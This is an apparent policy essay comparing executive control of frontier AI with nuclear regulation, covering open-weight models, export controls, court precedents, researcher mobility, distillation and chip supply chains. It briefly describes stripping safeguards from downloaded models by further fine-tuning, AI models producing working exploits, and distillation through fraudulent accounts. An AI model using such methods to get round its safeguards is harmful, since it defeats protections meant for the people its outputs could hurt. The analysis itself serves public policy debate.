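The Atomic Energy Act requires reactor operators to have a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its safety standards and application procedure. People whose interests a licence affects can ask for a hearing, and a federal appeals court can review the result. No more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party.

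The commission can also act quickly. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down at once, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It kept the plant closed for about two years, far longer than Anthropic's stoppage. But the commission gave its reasons publicly, and the owner knew which rules it had broken and could demand a hearing.

Statutory control of reactors reaches further than any power the executive has over AI, but it leaves officials less discretion because they have to justify their decisions by published standards. An AI developer needs no licence until the executive sends it a letter requiring one, and it can't know in advance what will prompt that letter.

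Critics of the administration conclude that the executive gained discretion over AI because Congress had passed no law about it. Soon after the June order, Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" argued that a compulsory licensing scheme without a statute would quickly fail in court, and that a voluntary one would avoid the problem as long as companies saw an advantage in joining. The Commerce letter gave companies a stronger reason to join. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". A person familiar with the June events told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House." The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. There is no evidence that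 this has happened, but the framework's secrecy would make it difficult to detect.

The opposite view is that this kind of power is weak, because it might not survive a lawsuit and using it harms American companies and provokes opposition. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the June controls, arguing that they deprived American defenders of a tool. Businesses that relied on Fable lost it without notice. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and the administration dropped the controls after 18 days. Kessler also had to defend them at a hearing on his budget, where he was asking Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million.

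The critics are right about short stoppages. Anthropic's fastest court victory over the Pentagon took 17 days, so a lawsuit against the export controls would probably have ended them no sooner than negotiation did. Suing would also have antagonised officials whose goodwill the company needed for its next release. Even a power that a court would strike down in a month is very useful against a firm whose models may lead the field for only a few months. But a company facing a permanent ban would have strong reason to sue and a fairly good chance of winning.

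The critics are less convincing about the cause, because the executive did have a statute, the 2018 Act. Congress wrote it for goods and blueprints that cross borders, with wide definitions, fast private orders and little judicial review, because officials sometimes have to stop a shipment before it sails. Lutnick applied those powers to a service with users across the United States. A new law would restrain the president only if it added safeguards the 2018 Act lacks. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against favouritism. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, would settle the doubt about remote use in the executive's favour.

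Whatever Congress decides, a letter like Lutnick's works only on a company that runs its model on its own servers and fears American penalties. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced Fable's exploit code in Anthropic's tests, and it stayed available throughout.

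## Open-weight models and the limits of national control

Anthropic could switch off Fable in June because it controlled the computers that ran it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines or rented ones. The developer can't see or refuse users' questions, doesn't know how many copies exist, and can't disable those copies by deleting the original files.

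Publishing a model's weights also gives users control over its safeguards. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out filters like Fable's classifiers and train the model a little further on chosen examples until it stops refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current regulation is not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose protections users can bypass. Some models have few protections to begin with. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

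For a government, denial therefore depends on a single decision before publication, which the developer usually makes. The American government had no say, for example, in how long Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced in August that it would wait two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

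### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of an open-weight model and the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, or about three months, because its score stayed the same as time passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

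Ergo's score matches that of Claude Fable 5, the model that the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw in June. Anyone can now download Ergo from the company whose researchers reported Fable's jailbreak.

The gap may be wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about three weeks later, so this estimate of the gap may already be too high.

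Government testers found somewhat smaller gaps in the summer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag on hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, matched that June 2026 model with a closed model from February 2026 on hacking and one from December 2025 overall. This places the open model closer to the frontier on hacking than in general, whereas comparing Raschka's figure with Epoch's suggests the opposite. The testers used different tests and models, so the contrast between three months and six or seven is probably weak evidence about hacking in particular.

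A three-month lag is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then overstates what it can do on other tasks.

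A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July the American and British institutes gave 41 hacking tasks to Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. This open-weight model reached that level within about five months of the release of Mythos 5, the other model that Anthropic withdrew in June.

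### Four months and forty-nine

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted about 49 months. Suppose an AI developer gives the government the full 30-day preview that the June order allows, then releases the model to the public, and an open-weight model equals it three months later. The comparable period is about four months, or a twelfth of the nuclear monopoly. With Epoch's figure for hacking, it is seven to eight months, still less than a sixth.

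"Exclusive access" overstates the government's position, because the government shares the model with the developer in the first month and with the public as well in the next three. During those four months, however, an order to one American company could still take that level of ability away from everyone else.

The four-month estimate leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company kept a model to itself for six months before showing it to the government, the American lead would be ten months instead of four. But only the company would have the model during those extra six months, and the president would benefit only if the company chose to share it or he could compel it to. A long trusted-partner stage under the June order would extend the lead further.

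It also leaves out the compute needed to run a model at scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer's graphics card holds. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent enough servers to run one copy, but running many thousands at once, as an army or intelligence service might want to, takes far more computing power. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American government may therefore lose its lead in what models can do long before the country loses its lead in how many copies it can run. For any given level of ability, however, the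 need for so much compute limits access only temporarily. A 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

The nuclear analogy's biggest omission is that each new closed model renews the AI lead for another four months, whereas the nuclear monopoly ended permanently with the first Soviet test. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have nearly all-or-nothing value, since even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance. On that view, no single open release matters as much as the Soviet test did, and the United States could stay a few months ahead indefinitely. In a few months, a government could fix many of the software flaws that a new model finds, but it could hardly build a lasting strategy around any one model.

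### What export controls reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage of production so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. For open-weight models, any such stage has to come before publication.

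American export regulations generally don't cover software that its owner has made freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain powerful closed models, but excluded published weights. *The open-weight paradox* criticises the rule because a company would have needed a licence to send such weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them where every foreign government could download them.

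The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its replacement focuses on hardware and, among other things, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. If it works, it will prevent some models from being built, which is the only dependable way to stop a company outside American jurisdiction from publishing them.

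The administration could do more about American developers but seems to have chosen not to. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary review of frontier models exempts open-weight models made by US companies. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right, because a review before publication matters more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Export controls would be a clumsy way to require such a review. As an essay in Just Security points out, they would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse by Americans.

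Chinese models are harder for the US government to control. Officials have suggested restricting them in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", and one proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

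Such measures could work against businesses. A bank or cloud provider would probably drop a Chinese model rather than risk a sanctions case, and the executive would gain a say over what American firms may build on. The measures would do much less against a hacker who already has the files. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling its software or sending updates to American customers. An antivirus program soon becomes ineffective without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Officials could enforce one against people who fear the law, but not against many of the people who worry them most.

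### The courts' narrow path

The executive would also need a law that covers what it wants to do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. This makes it harder for officials to apply an export statute that was not written with downloadable models in mind.

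Sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law that the Court said did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The Act also bars the president from using it to regulate trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Open weights are a file of numbers that anyone may download for free, so they arguably fit the exception at least as well as an app does.

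Congress has more room to restrict Chinese models. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the law affected free speech but upheld it largely because Congress was specifically worried about China collecting Americans' data. A statute about Chinese models might survive on similar grounds, though a model running on an American's own computer sends no data to China.

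### The encryption precedent

The closest precedent is the fight over exporting encryption in the 1990s. The US government then treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies spread abroad over the internet almost at once. The government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The restrictions did not apply to printed books, so his supporters meanwhile published the program's source code on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a version and turned it back into working software.

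Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials nearly unlimited discretion without adequate deadlines or court review. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. That April another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court never took up the question.

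Encryption shows how hard it is to restrict access to a program once it is public, but it is a weaker guide to what a government can do before publication. One person with an ordinary computer could write the encryption program PGP. Few American companies have the compute to train a frontier model, so the U.S. government can easily identify the ones that might publish one. It loses this advantage when the publisher is in Beijing, outside its jurisdiction.

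The speech argument also applies imperfectly to model weights. The Ninth Circuit judges emphasised that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and did not decide whether the version a computer runs has the same protection. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line or can read them the way a programmer reads code. But researchers study and modify published weights, and releasing them is one way of sharing results.

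Even people who want constitutional protection for AI doubt that the old "code is speech" argument is enough. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, considers the First Amendment questions the most important legal ones in the field but dismisses reliance on that argument as wishful thinking. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* observed that in a 2024 social media case, almost every justice seemed sceptical that using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that context.

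How much the government must prove to defend a rule on model weights depends on how a court classifies the rule. If the court treats it as restricting speech based on its content, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. LawAI notes that laws rarely survive that test. A court that saw the rule as aimed at what weights can do would probably require less proof.

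Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and go to court to defend a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. Lutnick's June letter included none of these protections. A licensing system with them would give the president much less discretion than he now has over closed models.

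A mistaken approval of a model's release is permanent, while a mistaken refusal delays the developer by some months. Officials could cite this difference to justify blocking a release while a court considers it. But officials also warned in the 1990s that the spread of strong encryption abroad would be irreversible. They were right, and strong encryption is now part of ordinary online banking and shopping. A judge should therefore probably ask for evidence about the particular model instead of accepting irreversibility as a sufficient reason.

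### Does diffusion weaken every executive?

No president can take back a model's weights once they have been released publicly, which may seem to weaken every executive. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Uren also argued that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed they could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users.

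One objection is that only the frontier matters. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories may pull further ahead by training directly on user feedback. If two governments are trying to break into each other's networks, the one with the better model may well win, however good the older model is. A four-month lead is valuable in that kind of contest, and the American executive keeps it if the leading companies cooperate.

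The objection is much weaker where an attacker needs only a certain level of skill. Epoch tested GLM-5.3, which was months behind the frontier, on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to the browser's more than 200 million users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. A better model elsewhere doesn't help a government keep this ability from criminals, except that defenders can use the better model to find the flaws first.

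Diffusion can also strengthen an executive against its own suppliers. An agency that downloads a model can try the two uses that Anthropic refused without asking anyone. Federal agencies already use Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and Ergo now gives them a stronger American one. A licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see what happens on a classified system.

How much this helps depends on the task. Surveillance means sorting enormous numbers of messages and records, and Interconnects expects open models to gain ground in that kind of repetitive work. A six-month-old model would probably be good enough. But Amodei objected that even Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a weaker model is likely to be worse. The agency would also need servers and technical staff, and Congress could refuse to pay for them. Still, a company's refusal does little to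 constrain the agency when an adequate substitute is free. Governments that could never build a frontier model gain even more. Just Security notes that most will build on open models, and would turn to Chinese ones if American companies stopped publishing theirs. Beijing could in principle restrict these, but the export controls it drafted in October exempt technology that is already public.

Losing control of a technology abroad can also give a president more power at home. Truman ordered the crash programme for the hydrogen bomb about five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Fear of Chinese models could justify new powers in the same way, and it seems to have started doing so, given the talk of sanctions and liability for hosts.

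Ball argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models, because investors cannot earn much from something that competitors will soon give away. He predicts that a world dominated by open models ends with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this prediction. If Ball is right, the spread of open models would eventually make the government the owner of the best models, just as it owned the bomb. His premise about investors' earnings looks doubtful for now. According to Epoch AI, open models were only about four months behind the frontier on average in the first months of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue still grew that spring.

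## Scientists, secrecy and the spread of know-how

Published weights let other people use a finished model. To build a better one they need know-how, which spreads through research papers, through people who change jobs and, to some extent, through a model's answers. The American government tried to stop nuclear know-how from spreading at all, with a rule that goes further than ordinary official secrecy.

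### Secret from birth

Nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so on this reading a physicist who works out a weapon design alone has created a secret. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers called such information "classified at birth" and argued that Congress wanted officials to have time to judge its importance before anyone revealed it.

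The doctrine gave the executive a say in who could know about the subject and work on it. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate people before they were given access, and it cut Britain off from this information, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, which ended his career as a government adviser without a trial.

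A 1979 case tested the government's power over publication. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, had asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. An editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

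In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, in what he believed was the first US order of its kind. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industry and many skilled people to build the bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful ban, but that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. In 1971, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the most important difference between the cases was that Congress had passed a statute covering the information in the magazine's article.

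The magazine asked Judge Warren to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a revealing weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren kept the order in force in the second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) ruling. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by a computer programmer that covered much of the same ground. The government abandoned the case after the secret had appeared elsewhere, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts, and no appeals court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. The executive had delayed publication by about six months, and only because the magazine had shown it the article in advance.

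Secrecy failed much more seriously inside the weapons programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Fuchs did most of the damage before the 1946 Act existed, so his case is stronger evidence against wartime secrecy than against the doctrine, although rules about who may have access do little to stop a spy who already has it.

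### Who builds AI, and where

No American statute makes AI research secret from birth. The government can classify work that it owns or controls, but most of the field developed in public. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Six of its eight inventors were born outside the United States, according to Lawfare. A definition as broad as the Atomic Energy Act's "Restricted Data" would now make the content of ordinary university courses secret. Without such a statute, a government trying to suppress an AI paper would have a case closer to the Pentagon Papers case, which it lost, than to the Progressive case, in which Judge Warren granted it an injunction.

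The people who produce this research are also spread across countries. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI gathering, and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led China by 46% to 27%. A smaller sample from the 2025 conference, taken by The Economist, put China at 37% and the United States at 32%. Among authors at American institutions, about 35% had taken their first degree in China, and about the same share in the United States. This implies that roughly two-thirds took their first degree abroad, an imperfect but probably close measure of how many are foreign-born.

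These counts may well exaggerate China's strength at the frontier. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while the best American researchers increasingly work for companies that publish little. The next count could understate China's strength, because an influential Chinese science association will give researchers no credit for papers at the 2026 conference, after a dispute reported by The Wire China (2026). But the American companies clearly depend on immigrants. All 11 researchers Meta named for its new superintelligence laboratory were immigrants, and seven were born in China, as Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

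Foreign scientists also helped build the bomb. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in December 1942. But the Army assigned him a bodyguard, and after the war the law forbade him to take what he knew to another country's weapons programme. AI researchers can usually leave for another employer. California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids researchers to take files, but what they remember is much harder to police. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese company Tencent as its chief AI scientist, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

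Such moves to China seem to be uncommon. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the best open-weight model. A single departure can matter a great deal, but preventing all departures would not have kept China out of the field. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its rivals in January 2025, had a foreign degree.

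### When the rule reaches the staff

The Commerce Department's June letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a foreign engineer who had helped train Mythos could not lawfully access it until the exemption two weeks later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

A company can't easily check the passports of millions of customers, but it already knows its employees' immigration status. An order covering only staff would therefore be much easier to obey, and the executive could keep it in force for longer. The Atomic Energy Act gives the president a say over who may work on nuclear weapons, and such an order would give him some of the same say over AI. It would be cruder than security clearance, because it would exclude people by nationality instead of investigating each one. A rule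 against Germans would not have caught Fuchs, who had become a British citizen by the time he reached Los Alamos.

Fewer people would be affected than the talent figures suggest, because many researchers from abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law doesn't treat as foreigners. The damage could still be serious. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who end up working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. If foreign staff also risked losing access to their own work overnight, more of them would presumably move to countries where American officials couldn't direct them. Matt Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that he found it hard to imagine losses to espionage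 as large as what Chinese researchers contribute to American AI. Fuchs alone took a great deal from the wartime bomb project, but the project could hardly have managed without its refugee scientists.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also use distillation to learn from a model's answers without hiring anyone who built the model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges.

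In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. According to the advisory, the companies send requests through intermediaries that obscure who is asking and grey-market resellers that get round the American companies' geographic restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. That may be too strong, because distillation passes on some of a model's abilities but not the computing power or engineering that produced them, and a copier has to start again whenever a better model comes out. Just Security more cautiously claims that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

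An AI company sells its model's answers, and a competitor can use any of them to train its own model. To keep those answers secret from the moment they exist, the government would have to ban the product. Exploding a bomb reveals much less about how to make one. Warren mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, but no photograph could have taught him to build the device.

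### Employees as a separate limit

The people who build a technology can object even when their employer doesn't. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition written by Leo Szilard. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through Army channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

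The scientists' campaign against the May-Johnson bill went far better. They formed a federation, opened an office in Washington and spent months explaining atomic energy to legislators. The 1946 Act put a civilian commission in charge, which was their main aim, but they lost on secrecy. An early version of McMahon's bill had a section on the dissemination of information. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress turned it into a section on the control of information, which included the rule on Restricted Data. The campaign moved the bomb from the Army to civilians appointed by the president, so it did little to reduce the president's power.

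In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the two uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder (2026) counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had written separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. By 10 March the open letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's leaders said they shared Anthropic's limits, but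 the company announced its Pentagon agreement the day after the letter appeared. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. The protest may have given OpenAI more leverage in asking for some limits, but the Pentagon still had a supplier.

The scientists of 1946 had two advantages over these employees. Congress was about to write the first law on atomic energy, and few people outside the project could explain the subject to its members. The protesters of 2018 and 2026 could put pressure only on their own employers, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Staff can be very powerful within a company, as happened at OpenAI after its board dismissed Sam Altman, but a walkout at one company mostly helps its competitors. A letter signed by employees of several companies is more promising, and signing one exposes them to much less antitrust risk than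 their employers would face for agreeing on common terms of sale. Such a letter would limit the executive only if enough signatories were willing to leave, or if they persuaded Congress to act.

### Is secrecy coming back?

AI companies may be starting to withhold research voluntarily, much as American physicists agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on uranium before any law required it. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose the size or training methods of its GPT-4 model, citing competition and safety. Google had more NeurIPS authors than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University had the most, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That could mean companies are publishing less, though the growth of Chinese research would also explain it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, gives companies another reason to hide their models' reasoning and check who their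 customers are.

Frontier know-how is probably harder to get than it was five years ago, but the law protects it much less than it protects nuclear know-how. The physicists' voluntary silence lasted because the government soon took over the work and later made disclosure a crime. AI companies rely mainly on trade-secret law, which doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same technique independently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, even an independent discovery is legally secret. The government's case against Morland depended entirely on that rule.

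Company secrecy also excludes the executive and Congress, which both had access to nuclear secrets. The executive owned the Restricted Data, and the 1946 Act entitled a joint committee of Congress to full and current information about the commission's work. AI companies, by contrast, own their secrets. Officials learned of the flaw in Fable's safeguards from Amazon, for example.

The executive gains from this secrecy only if the companies give it access to what they know, for example by previewing unreleased models. OpenAI suggested another form of access in February. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), the company said it wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the government used its models and advise on the risks. Those researchers could act as a check inside classified programmes, but the executive grants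 clearances and can withdraw them, as it did with Oppenheimer. A president given access by the companies would know what the strongest models could do while the public did not, and no federal statute gives a committee of Congress the right to information that the joint committee had in 1946.

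## AI chips compared with fissile material

Klyman and Piliero's comparison of AI chips to fissile material is the strongest part of the nuclear analogy. AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a president can require a licence to export them, whereas model weights and research papers cross borders as files.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas through long series of centrifuges to raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and around 90% for weapons. Plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, forms inside a reactor when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need large, specialised plants, so governments focus on controlling the plants rather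 than the mines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects such sites in nearly every country without nuclear weapons, and the main supplier countries coordinate their export rules. These controls have sometimes failed. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

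### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to ship about 5.9 million of them in 2026. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. But Nvidia owns no chip factories, and the companies that turn its designs into hardware are mostly in Asia and Europe.

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. Chinese factories use an older type of machine that has to print fine circuits in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese replacement until after 2030.

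TSMC, in Taiwan, took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Its process for Nvidia's newest generation fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, the best Chinese manufacturer, fits about 113 million.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers so that data reaches the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's output. Huawei's leading 2025 chip contained Korean memory and processors from TSMC, according to a teardown, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of these parts this year.

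Finally, a packaging plant joins processors and memory on a single base. TSMC leads in packaging too, but Huawei has more room to improve here than at the other stages because it can put more silicon in each package without printing finer circuits.

The American government owns none of these plants. It controls exports from the foreign ones through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that companies abroad make with American technology or tools. Advanced chip factories all use some American equipment, so TSMC may need a licence from Washington to ship a chip from Taiwan to China. A president can tighten or loosen the chip rules without other governments' consent, whereas nuclear controls depend on a treaty and on many governments' cooperation. Enforcing the chip rules is still much easier when the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments help.

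AI Frontiers argues that AI has no real equivalent of fissile material, because an export cartel works only if nobody can get the product elsewhere, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make what they can't buy. That is true, but the same applies to uranium enrichment, as Pakistan and North Korea showed. The useful comparison is how long each kind of restriction lasts and how much it costs to maintain.

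### Selling to China

The Biden administration began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied. The Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%.

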